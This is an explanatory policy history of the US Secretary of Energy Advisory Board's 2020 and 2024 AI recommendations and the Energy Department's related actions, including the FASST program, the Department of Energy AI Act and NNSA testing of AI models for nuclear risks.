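# The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's 2023–24 recommendations on artificial intelligence

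## How the board came to advise on AI, 2020 to July 2024

In 2024 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, gave US Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm three short reports on artificial intelligence. The main one, *Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Department of Energy*, is a memorandum dated July 30, 2024. It covers how the department should organize its AI work and what guardrails (rules and checks) it should place on AI projects that use its resources. A companion report from the same day covers the power supply of data centers, and a third, from December, covers using AI to help with permitting clean energy projects. The memorandum responded to a request Granholm made after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

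Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977 because it was worried about energy shortages. The department now works on energy, basic science and nuclear security, which includes the upkeep of the country's nuclear weapons. Much of that work happens in 17 national laboratories, nearly all of which contractors run for the government. The EFI Foundation's *Innovation Report Rollout presentation* (2023) groups them by their place in the department: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore do the science of nuclear weapons, while Argonne, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, SLAC and half a dozen others do mostly open research. The laboratories matter for AI because they hold large stores of scientific data, some of it secret, and the government's largest computing facility. Outside scientists can compete for time on part of that facility. The laboratories have used their computers mainly to simulate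 physics, and the board acknowledged in its memorandum that private companies now had more computing power.

### What the board is

The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter*, filed with Congress on August 26, 2024, describes the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature." The Secretary appoints about 20 members for terms of up to two years and can remove them at will. They receive travel expenses but no pay. Some serve as experts in their own right and others as representatives of a field, such as energy resources, economics or business. The department estimates the board's yearly cost at $400,000 and its staff time at 2.1 full-time posts.

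A department employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves its agenda and attends it. Meetings are open to the public unless the Secretary closes them. Smaller working groups can draft advice, but they must bring it to the full board for "full deliberation and discussion" rather than send it to the department themselves, and they cannot decide anything on the board's behalf. The 2024 charter came a month after the AI memorandum, but the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2022), which was in force at the time, had the same terms on these points.

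Neither charter obliges the Secretary to reply. The Department of Energy's archive lists about 40 board reports going back to 1994, but a separate departmental response to only one of them, the report on entrepreneurship at the national laboratories. Whether the board's advice has any effect therefore depends on whether the Secretary wants it and stays in office long enough to act on it. Granholm had less than six months left in office when she received the AI memorandum.

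### The 2020 report and the office that answered it

An earlier board had already studied AI. In 2019 Rick Perry, Energy Secretary in the first Trump administration, asked how the department could best apply AI to its missions and its own operations, and the board formed a working group that October. Board members Samantha Ravich of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and Thomas Rosenbaum, president of the California Institute of Technology, led the group. Ten outsiders from universities, defense research laboratories and software companies joined them, including Jill Hruby, who later ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

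The group interviewed department leaders and visited four of the 17 laboratories. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board published the group's final report, dated August 10, 2020, with its working papers. In it, the group described good research in a badly connected organization. The department had no system for sharing data, models or lessons learned, so every AI project started from nothing. Scientists told the group that they had been forced to become AI experts just to do their own research. In the group's view, the neglect of cybersecurity for AI "threatens our entire national security apparatus." People who wanted an AI career in the department or its laboratories saw no path to one.

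The group proposed a central body, the "DOE-wide AI Capability," with lasting leadership and long-term funding. This body would track AI projects at all the laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, and run a shared data repository. It would screen that data for secrets, and collect and share good cybersecurity practices. The group also wanted binding rules on which data to generate and keep, and a workforce strategy with defined careers and training. It cited as a possible model the professional corps of purchasing officials that Congress had created for the Defense Department about thirty years earlier.

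In its preliminary findings of March 12, 2020, the group recommended that the department start preparing for a "regulator function," since AI would eventually need some form of assessment, inspection and regulation. The group replaced this item with data governance in its final list. The dropped item was brief and vague, but it was the group's only recommendation for overseeing AI systems themselves rather than the data, staff and networks around them.

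The department already had a nominal coordinating body, the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, which Perry had announced on September 5, 2019, and which had since built a database of more than 300 AI projects. Its director, Cheryl Ingstad, answered the preliminary findings on April 10, 2020, in a memorandum that the board printed as an appendix. She agreed with most of them and mainly argued that the proposed central body matched her office's mission. She objected to centralization because it could separate AI specialists from the people who knew the grid, the networks or the weapons work. She also found the group's slogan, "AI for Science and Science of AI," too narrow for a department with so many operational duties.

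Ingstad's reply also shows that her office had little settled authority. The document defining its powers was still circulating for approval, and she asked the working group to advise on what they should be. Four months later, when the office was almost a year old, the group concluded that the department still lacked a coordinated AI strategy and an office able to carry one out.

The department dissolved the office in December 2023 and moved its work mainly to the Office of Science and the chief information officer, a spokesperson told FedScoop (*Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*). By then, a new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies had taken over the coordinating role. The department has since reused the old name. According to its current page, *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, the office now has the task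 of setting up a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory, a different job from the one Perry gave the original office.

### The meeting at SLAC, October 26, 2023

Granholm's board began work in September 2021, and its first reports were about the electricity grid. It focused on AI at a public meeting on October 26, 2023, four days before the executive order. The Federal Register's *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (2023), the official notice of the meeting, listed AI as the only discussion topic. The board met at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in Menlo Park, California, and the public could follow online.

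The agenda, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB) Public Meeting*, set aside four hours, including breaks. After a welcome from the board's chair, Arun Majumdar, Granholm had half an hour for an update and members' questions. Next was a 45-minute panel on AI at the national laboratories with Rick Stevens, who headed computing, environment and life sciences at Argonne; Jason Pruet, director of advanced simulation and computing at Los Alamos; and John Sarrao, director of SLAC. The speakers came from both open science and the weapons program. Helena Fu moderated. Her title was director of critical and emerging technology, although the department did not launch the office of that name until about six weeks later.

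Fu also moderated the second panel, an hour on "Private Sector Perspectives," although two of its four speakers were scholars at Stanford. Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist and co-director of the university's institute for human-centered AI, and Amy Zegart studies national security and intelligence at the Hoover Institution. The other two speakers were Lane Dilg, head of strategic partnerships at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Bill Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, whose chips power most AI training. No one on either panel came from an electric utility or from an independent group working on AI's risks. After lunch, Majumdar was scheduled to lead a half-hour discussion of AI between the board and Granholm, followed by 15 minutes of public comment.

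Minutes of the October meeting were to be posted on the board's website, according to the notice, but neither minutes nor a recording appears to be available. The Department of Energy's *Summary Minutes* (2023) are public for the previous meeting, held in July 2023 at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The October agenda shows whom the board arranged to hear, but it can't be used to trace any later recommendation to a speaker.

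### The executive order and the Secretary's request

Biden's order of October 30, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, assigned work to many federal agencies. The Energy Department had 180 days, until late April 2024, to publish a report on how AI could improve the planning, permitting, financing and running of the electric grid. It also had to set up an office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies "across Department of Energy programs and the 17 National Laboratories," as quoted in *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). The order required a chief AI officer too, and Fu took that post as well as the directorship of the new office, as Taylor reported in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (2023).

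The assignment closest to AI safety had a deadline of 270 days. Biden directed the department to plan testbeds, which are facilities for trying out systems under controlled conditions, and tools for evaluating AI models, and to build both as far as its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or a danger to critical infrastructure or energy security. He also directed the department to develop model guardrails to reduce those risks. The department was well suited to this work because few other agencies could judge whether a chatbot's answer about a nuclear weapon was accurate enough to be dangerous.

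Granholm's request to the board was much narrower. According to the board's memorandum, she wanted guidance on how the department "should organize itself to execute on this EO." The board described her request in one sentence, whereas Perry's 2019 charge had filled most of a page and named eight topics to examine. As background, the board quoted only the order's passage on the grid report, omitting the testbeds and the instruction to create an office. It then broadened the question on its own initiative to cover the department's strengths in AI, what the department could do for national security, and what guardrails it should adopt. The memorandum contains no program of AI safety research, partly because Granholm had asked about organization and the order had already assigned the evaluation work to the department.

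### From working group to memorandum

By mid-December 2023, the board had an Artificial Intelligence Working Group. A Federal Register notice of December 20, 2023 listed an update from the group on the agenda for a virtual meeting on January 16, 2024, along with updates from groups on clean energy deployment and laboratory entrepreneurship. A department official signed the meeting's cancellation on December 27. The Federal Register notice of the cancellation, published on January 3, 2024, gives no reason.

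The group's membership is unknown. The memorandum contains no names, whereas the 2020 report listed all twelve members of its working group. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's closing report, *Observations and Recommendations* (2025), lists only the members of the whole board. Seventeen of them served throughout the group's work, including Majumdar, vice-chair Madelyn Creedon, the engineer John Dabiri and the physicist Shirley Ann Jackson. The list does not show which of them drafted the AI advice, or whether outsiders helped, as they had in 2020.

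The board next met on April 9, 2024, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The March 15 Federal Register notice listed a discussion of working group reports but did not name their subjects. Two reports are dated April 2024, one on the grid and one on laboratory entrepreneurship, and neither is about AI. The 180-day deadline for the department's report on AI and the grid passed later that month, before the board had given its advice on AI.

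When the department announced its own steps under the order at the end of the month, it also disclosed that the board had set up a second AI group, on the energy needs of data centers. Axios' *Department of Energy dives into promises and perils of AI* (2024) reported that the group would consult utilities and others, and MeriTalk's *DoE Unveils Risks for AI Use in Energy Sectors* reported that its recommendations were due by June.

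Both groups' papers reached the full board on July 30, exactly nine months after Biden signed the order. The advice on how to organize came more than seven months after the department had made its main organizational choice, when it opened its coordinating office in December with a director in place. The Federal Register notice of July 8, 2024, listed the data center recommendation first on the agenda and "the role of DOE in AI" second. The board had two and a quarter hours online for both, including the roll call, remarks from the department and public comments.

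## What the board recommended in July and December 2024

The AI memorandum that the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board took up on July 30 has only four pages of text. The board began it by attributing AI's recent advances to cheap storage, large amounts of data and, most recently, better and cheaper computing power. It added that AI, like social media, brings many risks and potential abuses that require guardrails.

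### The department's strengths

The board listed computing first among the department's strengths. The laboratories' computers run on the same kinds of chips that private companies use for AI, but so far scientists have used them mostly for "physics-based computing," in which they write equations for something such as the flow of heat and the computer solves them. The board thought the department could also "easily" use these computers for data-driven computing, in which a program learns patterns from a large set of examples.

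That is probably true of the hardware, but checking the results is harder. A scientist can often trace a wrong answer in a simulation back to an equation or an input, but usually can't do this with a trained model. A 2023 report that Rick Stevens of Argonne helped organize warned that the "black box" nature of AI models "confounds our ability to validate the results," according to the American Institute of Physics. The board's memorandum does not address this problem.

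Private companies' greater computing power, which the board acknowledged, weakens the case for the department as a builder of very large AI models, but the other four strengths on the board's list don't depend on having the biggest machines:

- **Research funding.** The department is the largest funder of research in the physical sciences, national security and the environment, so its choices about AI also affect universities and companies.
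- **Regional hubs.** The 17 laboratories are spread across the country, and the board thought they could serve as centers for research on local problems.
- **Security and competitiveness.** The NNSA already uses large-scale computing for nuclear, biological and cybersecurity work. The board also expected AI to bring major advances in quantum information, materials science and molecular design, and to help protect the energy system.
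- **Energy projects on the ground.** The department had more than $100 billion for competitive grants and even more for loans. It could try out AI with the companies it funded, for example in choosing sites and getting permits, and improve the method with each round of funding.

### The proposed organization

The board's main proposal was that the department "should consider creating an internal organization," which it suggested calling AI for US Competitiveness and Security. The organization would coordinate the department's AI work and act as its point of contact for other agencies, the laboratories, universities and companies. It could also develop AI algorithms with those partners, make computing more energy-efficient and help prepare the power system to supply AI with clean and affordable energy. Its mandate would range from basic science to demonstration projects and national security.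 The board did not want to tie it to one field, because new uses of AI are hard to predict.

Unlike the central body that the 2020 working group had wanted, the new organization would do technical work as well as coordination.

According to the board, the department's organizations excel under five conditions:

1. They have a clear mission, with values, goals and measures of success.
2. Their staff match the best outside experts in technical skill.
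3. They have enough money to set off further investment by government, companies and philanthropists.
4. Their leader knows the field and can also build a team, work with outsiders and manage resources well.
5. The Secretary is directly involved and protects them.

The board wrote that "history has shown" this, but named no organization that had met the conditions or failed because it didn't meet them. Most of the list would suit any government office. Matching the best outside experts is especially hard in AI, where large companies compete for the same people, and the memorandum doesn't address pay or hiring rules. An organization that relies on the Secretary's protection is also vulnerable whenever the Secretary changes.

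The mandate was broad, but the board suggested "perhaps a small team" to carry it out. The team could draw on the laboratories for talent but should also bring in leading experts from universities and companies, "with the goal of challenging the laboratory scientists." It would also find uses for the department's computers and other infrastructure beyond traditional laboratory research. The board seems to have worried that the laboratories, on their own, would apply AI only to the work they already did.

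A small team can coordinate and provoke, but it could hardly also develop new algorithms and help manage the country's energy infrastructure. The board did not rank these tasks. It also did not mention the coordinating office whose opening E&E News had reported in *DOE launches AI office* (2023). It is unclear from the memorandum whether the board wanted to enlarge that office, replace it or set up something alongside it.

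The board also suggested that the Secretary form a small AI advisory group of "thought leaders" from industry, academia and the broader community. The group would guide her in overseeing the new organization. The board did not explain how the group's role would differ from its own.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board made most of its proposals tentatively. It described both the advisory group and opening some of the department's computers to outsiders as "worth considering," called the organization itself "worth DOE considering," and used "should consider" twice. In its closing report of January 2025, the board dropped these hedges and listed the organization and the guardrails as plain recommendations, but left out the advisory group.

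### Guardrails and open computing

The board divided the department's AI work by sensitivity. It said that in "many national security research areas," only people with a security clearance should have access to the computers and data. For "non-critical" science, of which climate prediction was its only example, the board thought the department might open part of its computing facilities to AI projects in the public interest.

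To open its facilities, the department would take five steps. It would share some computing power and storage with researchers inside and outside the laboratories. Any new machines it bought for this purpose would be designed for AI. It would publish datasets that anyone could use to train AI, along the lines of Data Commons, a website that pools public data. It would also publish algorithms, much as programmers share code on GitHub. Finally, it would ensure that the results of AI work at its facilities were public and met "standards created by the guardrails, as noted in the Executive Order."

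This list appears under the question of what guardrails to adopt, but its first four items widen access and only the last is a check. That check depended on standards the board neither supplied nor identified. The White House's order had mostly told agencies to write standards. The Commerce Department was to produce guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI in coordination with the Secretary of Energy, and the Energy Department was to develop its own model guardrails. The guidelines and the department's evaluation plan were both due on July 26, four days before the board met.

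The board cited "a recent report from the White House" for the idea of open computing. The link leads to a White House announcement, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), which was 18 months old by then. The task force, a federal advisory committee, had drawn up a plan for a shared national facility where researchers and students without a large company's resources could get computing power, data and training.

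That plan is far more detailed than the memorandum. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposes an open zone for ordinary science and a secure zone for legally protected data, each with its own access rules. Users would have to work in the United States or belong to an American organization, and would take regular training on rights and responsibilities. An ethics board would help set criteria for judging proposed projects on privacy and civil rights. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $750 million every two years to keep the equipment current.

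The Energy Department's board adopted the aim of this plan but proposed no equivalent access rules, review process or budget. The executive order had required the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the national facility within 90 days. The memorandum does not link the department's open computing to that pilot, so outside researchers might have faced two separate schemes.

The board gives its most direct guidance on harm in the last paragraph. It wrote that companies create value for the public but are also driven by financial returns and shareholders. AI that the department supports has no such purpose, so "its values ought to be different." The board recommended that the department consider whether a project would increase inequity or bias, lead to social unrest or pose a risk to national security. The department could then refuse to enable the project, or put guardrails in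 place beforehand to limit the harm.

### A climate model and a weapons dataset

Suppose a university team wants to use a laboratory's computers to train a model that predicts local rainfall. Under the board's advice, the team could apply for computing time and storage on machines built for AI, and the training data, algorithm and results would be public. But if a team at Los Alamos wanted to train a model on records of nuclear weapons tests, only people with security clearances could use the data or the computers.

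Even the rainfall model could count as increasing inequity. If wealthy areas have better weather records, the model may work best there, and officials who rely on it may spend flood protection money in the wrong places. The department would then have to refuse the project, ask for better data, or accept the flaw and warn users. The memorandum doesn't specify who would make this decision or how much harm is too much, and it gives the team no way to appeal.

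The weapons project's clearance rule controls who does the work but does not test what the finished model can reveal or whether its answers are reliable. The only check on the board's list is publishing the results, which is impossible when they are secret. The board also did not address whether a model trained on secret data should stay secret, or whether cleared staff could use it on a less protected network.

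Many projects fall between these two. Molecular design, which the board praised as a field where AI could bring major advances, can help chemists find new poisons as well as new medicines. *AI for Science, Energy and Security* (Stevens, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides prepared for the board's October 2023 meeting, listed "new approaches to chemical weapons" among the security risks of AI. The memorandum gives no test for whether a molecular dataset is "non-critical" and doesn't specify whether the laboratory, the new organization or the NNSA would decide.

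Sorting datasets one at a time may not be enough either, because a harmless dataset can become a security risk when combined with other information, as the White House warned in the executive order. It told a council of federal data officers to write guidelines for security reviews, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy and others. Agencies then had to review their own data, including for the risk that someone could use it to train AI that helps with weapons. The board asked for public datasets without mentioning any review before release, although the 2020 working group had wanted data in its shared repository to be screened for secrets.

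The advice to publish algorithms has a similar gap. It could cover only the code for training a model, or also the model's weights, the numbers it has learned from its data, which the memorandum does not mention. The order treated the release of weights for powerful models as a separate question, because outsiders who have them can remove a model's safeguards as well as improve it.

### What the memorandum leaves out

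The word "safety" does not appear in the memorandum, and "safe" appears only in the title of the executive order. The board did not propose that the department evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities. It also did not mention red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the weakness. It did not suggest research on controlling AI systems, such as how to keep them from acting against their operators' instructions.

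These ideas were already circulating in the department. Deputy Secretary David Turk had said the department could play "an incredibly important role" by developing ways to assess and red-team AI models, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach to national* (2023). The slides by Stevens and his colleagues had also included biological threats, nuclear proliferation and faster cyberwarfare. The board mainly treated national security as a field that AI could strengthen, and mentioned a project's risk to national security only in its closing list of possible harms.

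The executive order had given the department the job of testing AI models for nuclear or biological risks, which is different from regulating the companies that make them. There was a case for keeping the department out of regulation. Stevens thought it "probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation," AIP reported. But even if the board kept to Granholm's question about organization, it could have named who should run the testing without designing a research program.

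The memorandum also includes no budget or deadlines. The board gave no figure for its condition of "sufficient resources" and did not suggest which of its steps should come first.

The board wanted a talented team but did not recommend a program to train more such people either. By contrast, the White House had told the department to set up a pilot program with the goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at DOE* (2024), published less than two months after the memorandum, covers both trustworthy AI and the workforce, and calls the department's role in AI policy "vastly understudied."

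### The data center testbed

The board made a more concrete proposal about computing in its other July report, on powering data centers. It called for a "data-center-scale AI testbed" within the department, where scientists from the laboratories, universities and companies would work together, as described in Axios' *Energy Department's advisers call for agency's own AI data center testbed* (2024). They would develop and measure ways to use less energy in training AI models and in inference (running the models after training). They would also study how a data center could adjust its demand to the needs of the grid, such as by delaying non-urgent work when power is short.

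The testbed would be separate from the department's supercomputers. Data Center Dynamics' *US DOE considers building AI data center testbed* contrasted it with two of them, Frontier and Aurora, which scientists use for research and defense work. A separate facility makes sense because researchers could interrupt or slow its computers without disrupting other scientists' simulations.

The executive order's testbeds were for evaluating the dangers of AI models, whereas the board's would measure energy use and flexibility. The same machines could in principle be used for both purposes, but the board did not propose that.

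The working group on data centers had consulted Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, chipmakers and power companies, among others. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board later cited past work by government and industry on high-performance computing as a model for the testbed. It also wanted the department to explore training AI with the laboratories and private partners, to demonstrate and publicize what it could do.

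A public testbed could help with distrust between companies and the government. Axios reported that commercial secrecy limits what officials can learn about data centers' demand for power. Developers also sometimes send several requests for the same facility, said Tom Wilson of the Electric Power Research Institute, a coauthor of the report, so adding up the requests overstates demand. Measurements from a testbed could show how much power a given AI task needs and how far a data center can cut back, but not how many data centers companies intend to build. The board's later summary of the proposal does not specify the testbed's site, its cost, or which results companies would have to share.

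### The December report on clean energy

The board returned to AI at its December 10, 2024 meeting, according to the Federal Register notice. Its *Recommendations on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Clean Energy Deployment* (2024) covers permits, grid connections and power line planning. Majumdar chaired the working group, which spent two months on the report and looked for ways to speed up existing procedures rather than change them.

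The board gave trust much more attention in December than in its July memorandum. Electric utilities adopt new technology slowly, partly because they have to keep the power on. The board wanted developers to build AI tools carefully enough to create no new risks. It recommended pilot projects that would adapt a general tool to a particular setting and then try it in real use. These trials would test both the technology and how the people affected were involved. The board reasoned that permitting agencies would need to see successful examples before they were confident enough to adopt AI.

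The board also recommended a standardized, secure data platform for the energy industry. AI tools need good data, but utilities and developers hold private and commercially sensitive information, so the platform would need strong security and ways to anonymize the data. In July the board had asked for open datasets without discussing these limits.

The national laboratories would help identify the most useful and feasible applications and develop tools for them, while the department would bring together engineers, academics, companies and policymakers. The board suggested a prize for promising tools and funding for companies that build them, perhaps through ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research. By April 2024 the department was already working with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on PolicyAI, a test bed for software to assist with environmental reviews, MeriTalk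 reported. The December report does not mention PolicyAI.

The evidence for large time savings was thin. One person the working group interviewed estimated that AI could cut a year from a standard 4.5-year federal environmental review. The board did not name the person or explain the calculation. The group interviewed people at Microsoft, three renewable energy developers, a grid operator and several other organizations, but its list includes no national laboratory, community group or permitting agency.

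The board found that AI tools "will assist and augment, not replace," the technical judgment of human experts. Though listed as a finding, this is a condition that someone has to enforce. The board treated it as one in its recommendations, where it asked for transparency in how AI systems reach decisions and for training and support for the people who use them.

Keeping a person in charge may still be difficult. The board suggested, for example, using AI to summarize large volumes of public comments on a proposed project. If the summary leaves out an important objection, the official making the decision may never learn of it. The planned pilots could measure how often this happens by having people read the same comments in full, but the board did not specify such a test or an acceptable error rate.

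## What the department did under Secretary Granholm, to January 2025

Granholm does not appear to have responded publicly to the AI memorandum. She may have responded in person at the meetings on July 30 or December 10, 2024, but minutes of those meetings do not appear to be available. The July agenda listed remarks only as "from the Department of Energy." The December agenda, published in the Federal Register, scheduled Granholm to speak shortly before a discussion of the clean energy report.

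Granholm did reply in detail to some other advisers. On January 8, 2025, twelve days before she left office, she wrote to the 21st Century Energy Workforce Advisory Board, which had sent her a strategy four months earlier. In the letter, which the Department of Energy posted, she agreed with nearly all of the board's recommendations and sorted them into work already under way, steps to take within a year and longer-term ideas. She also attached responses to specific items. Congress had created the workforce board by law and told it to write the strategy, so its report was harder to leave unanswered than the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's four pages of tentative suggestions.

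The companion report on data centers got a little more attention. In a press release of August 22, the Department of Energy (2024) noted the report's 16 recommendations and said it was "actively engaging" on them, but did not commit to any. The release does not mention the AI memorandum. Granholm's remarks that month were also about electricity. She told reporters that the country would "emphatically" have enough energy for AI, according to Axios' *Granholm confident in quenching AI's energy thirst* (2024), and hinted that talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about their power needs would lead to announcements. In March she had said that demand from data centers kept her up at night.

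In its closing report of January 2025, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board restated its AI advice but did not describe any response from the department. The board had said the previous July that the proposed organization should play "a coordination role," but the January report said it should "lead these efforts."

### Actions that came before the advice

By July 30, the department had already carried out or proposed several of the board's suggestions, including a national AI program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST).

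| The board's advice, July 30, 2024 | The department's nearest action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Create an internal AI organization | Opened the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | December 12, 2023 |
| Open some computers to AI projects in the public interest | Kept the Summit supercomputer running for AI research | Announced by December 13, 2023 |
| Put guardrails on the AI projects it supports | Tested AI models for dangerous abilities, which is a different kind of check | Under way by December 13, 2023 |
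| Publish datasets for training AI | Proposed to prepare its scientific data for AI under FASST | May 7, 2024 |
| Build a data center testbed | Said it was "actively engaging" on the data center report | August 22, 2024 |

Only the last of these actions came after the board's meeting, so the others can't be responses to the memorandum.

The wording of the memorandum suggests that the working group drafted it well before July. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board wrote that the department "has been asked to issue" a report on AI and the grid, as if the report were still to come, although it was due in late April. The board also did not name the new office or FASST. The working group existed by mid-December 2023, so it could have written much of the text before the office had done anything visible.

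Early drafting does not fully explain why the board left out FASST and the office, though. The board had twelve weeks after the announcement of FASST to add a sentence about it, and it omitted both again in January 2025. It had also been in contact with the department's planners. Helena Fu, who ran the office, and Rick Stevens of Argonne, a leading advocate of FASST, had both taken part in the board's October 2023 meeting. Most likely the board wrote general advice while the staff carried out a separate plan of their own. The board may also have thought the office too weak for the job, but it did not put that in writing.

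The office was in some ways narrower than the body the board wanted. It covered AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors, E&E News reported. Its main task was to coordinate work at the laboratories and other offices, whereas the board wanted a team of outside experts who would also develop algorithms and challenge the laboratories' scientists.

The department had done more on open computing than the memorandum suggests. Fu told a House committee, in *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2023), that the department had extended the life of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, through October 2024. The extension was partly to support the National AI Research Resource, the shared national facility that had inspired the board's advice. Scientists could also use Summit or the newer Frontier to process legally protected data, such as personal information, under special security rules. This work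 falls between the only two kinds the board had described, one for people with clearances and one open to the public.

### What FASST was meant to do

FASST grew out of planning at the laboratories that began years before Granholm asked the board for advice. More than 1,300 researchers contributed between 2019 and 2022, according to slides by Stevens (2024), *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*. In the summer of 2023, laboratory staff published a 200-page report on AI for science and security, which the department drew on to brief Congress. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) described the initiative as partly a successor to the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which had prepared the department for a new generation of supercomputers. Stevens expected the AI program to be "several times or more" that size.

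Deputy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at a technology fair in Washington on May 7, 2024. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) reported that he asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry." The department published a roadmap on July 16, two weeks before the board met.

The program had four parts, each feeding the next:

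1. **Data.** The laboratories would gather results from experiments and simulations and put them into a form suitable for training AI. The department runs 34 facilities where visiting scientists use equipment such as X-ray sources, so it has a great deal of such data.
2. **Computing.** They would train models on the department's existing supercomputers and build new ones that use less energy.
3. **Models.** They would make foundation models, which learn from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. One group would serve open science and another, national security.
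4. **Applications.** Researchers would adapt these models to particular problems, such as controlling a power grid or designing a material.

Stevens sketched eleven possible subject areas for the models, from carbon storage to nuclear security. For example, researchers might train a materials model on large collections of chemical data, then adapt it to batteries and use it to suggest compounds that need less lithium. Automated laboratories could make and test the best candidates, and the results would go back into the training data. The department and Microsoft had already used part of this process to produce a battery material with 70% less lithium.

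Private companies had more computing power than the laboratories, but Fu argued that FASST would work on problems that companies won't or can't invest in. This argument is reasonable for models trained on weapons data, which companies can't see, but weaker for fields such as drug design or battery chemistry, where companies have the money and a commercial reason to compete.

The department made few specific promises about safety. In its July announcement, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it said it would use FASST to study the "properties of AI systems at scale" and to promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy. Axios reported in May that researchers would build foundation models partly to learn how such models work and what makes one trustworthy. This makes some sense because scientists who train a model themselves can examine its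 data and inner workings, which companies often keep secret. But the announcement did not name any tests a model would have to pass or any results that would lead the department to hold one back.

### Staff and partners

The program would have needed far more people than the "small team" the board had suggested. Stevens estimated "on the order of 2,000 more staff" to develop and evaluate new models, according to a comment the software trade group SIIA (2024) sent to the department. For comparison, the Exascale Computing Project had just over 1,000 people, and Stevens's slides listed 327 developers for Meta's Llama 3 model.

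Hiring them would have been difficult. In 2023 one of the department's scientific advisory committees warned of "much anxiety" among staff on the exascale project, who did not know what would follow it. The committee saw a risk that many would leave for private companies. A large AI program might have persuaded some of them to stay, but it would also have had to compete for a small pool of experts with companies that could pay more.

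The department planned to share the work with universities and companies. Its laboratories had already helped found the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of scientists working on very large AI models for research. In the autumn of 2024, the new office invited the public, including universities, AI developers, data center operators and startups, to comment on how to run FASST. The deadline was November 11, six days after a presidential election that left the program's future to another administration.

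### Money and the Department of Energy AI Act

FASST needed money from Congress. President Biden's budget request included $455 million, which Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies called "a starting point." He told Axios that the program would arguably require tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staff member whom the laboratories had briefed in 2023 said they had discussed support on that scale.

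Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill on July 10, 2024, to establish the program in law. It would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported, more than five times the budget request. Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the department was asking for this money in an election year.

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) was much more specific than the board's memorandum. As Manchin and Murkowski introduced it, the bill gave the Secretary 180 days to set up a central AI program. At least eight research centers would follow, each inside a national laboratory with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. Laboratories would compete to host the centers, and each center would need a research goal and a technical plan for reaching it within seven years. The board had wanted outsiders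 to challenge the laboratories, but the senators put the laboratories in charge and asked them to bring in universities and companies.

The senators also dealt with several matters that the board had left out:

- **Safety research.** The department would study AI risks, reliability and alignment, which the bill defined as research aimed at making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions."
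- **Risk evaluation.** A separate program would assess and reduce the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments and the intelligence agencies.
- **Release of models.** The department would develop ways to make sure that open science models "are released responsibly," and that secret ones stay secure.
- **Training.** Undergraduate and graduate students would get more research experience in advanced AI.

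In these provisions, lawmakers put safety research into a plan for the department without making the department a regulator. The provisions listed duties but would have left the hard choices, such as when a model is too dangerous to release, to the Secretary.

The Senate energy committee, which Manchin chaired, replaced the bill's entire text and sent it to the full Senate on November 21. The bill lapsed when Congress ended its session in early January 2025 without passing it. When Granholm left, the government was running on a stopgap measure because Congress had not passed a full-year budget, and FASST was still a detailed proposal without the law or new money it needed.

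### Testing AI models for nuclear and other risks

The department made more progress on testing, which did not depend on the bill. Fu told the House committee in December 2023 that the department was already red-teaming AI models. Laboratories that work for the NNSA were studying how AI could help an adversary understand nuclear devices. The NNSA was also working with companies to analyze their models' output and inform possible safeguards.

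Companies need the government's help to judge a model's answers about weapon design, because any employees who could do so would be handling nuclear secrets. Fu similarly said that industry alone could not know all the relevant threats, since much of the information belongs to the intelligence and national security agencies.

The AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2024 that NNSA specialists had been testing its Claude models since April to see whether they would reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Neither side had published detailed results by the time Granholm left office. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of the questions that worked would itself be dangerous, but it left outsiders unable to judge how thorough the tests were or how much risk the testers had found.

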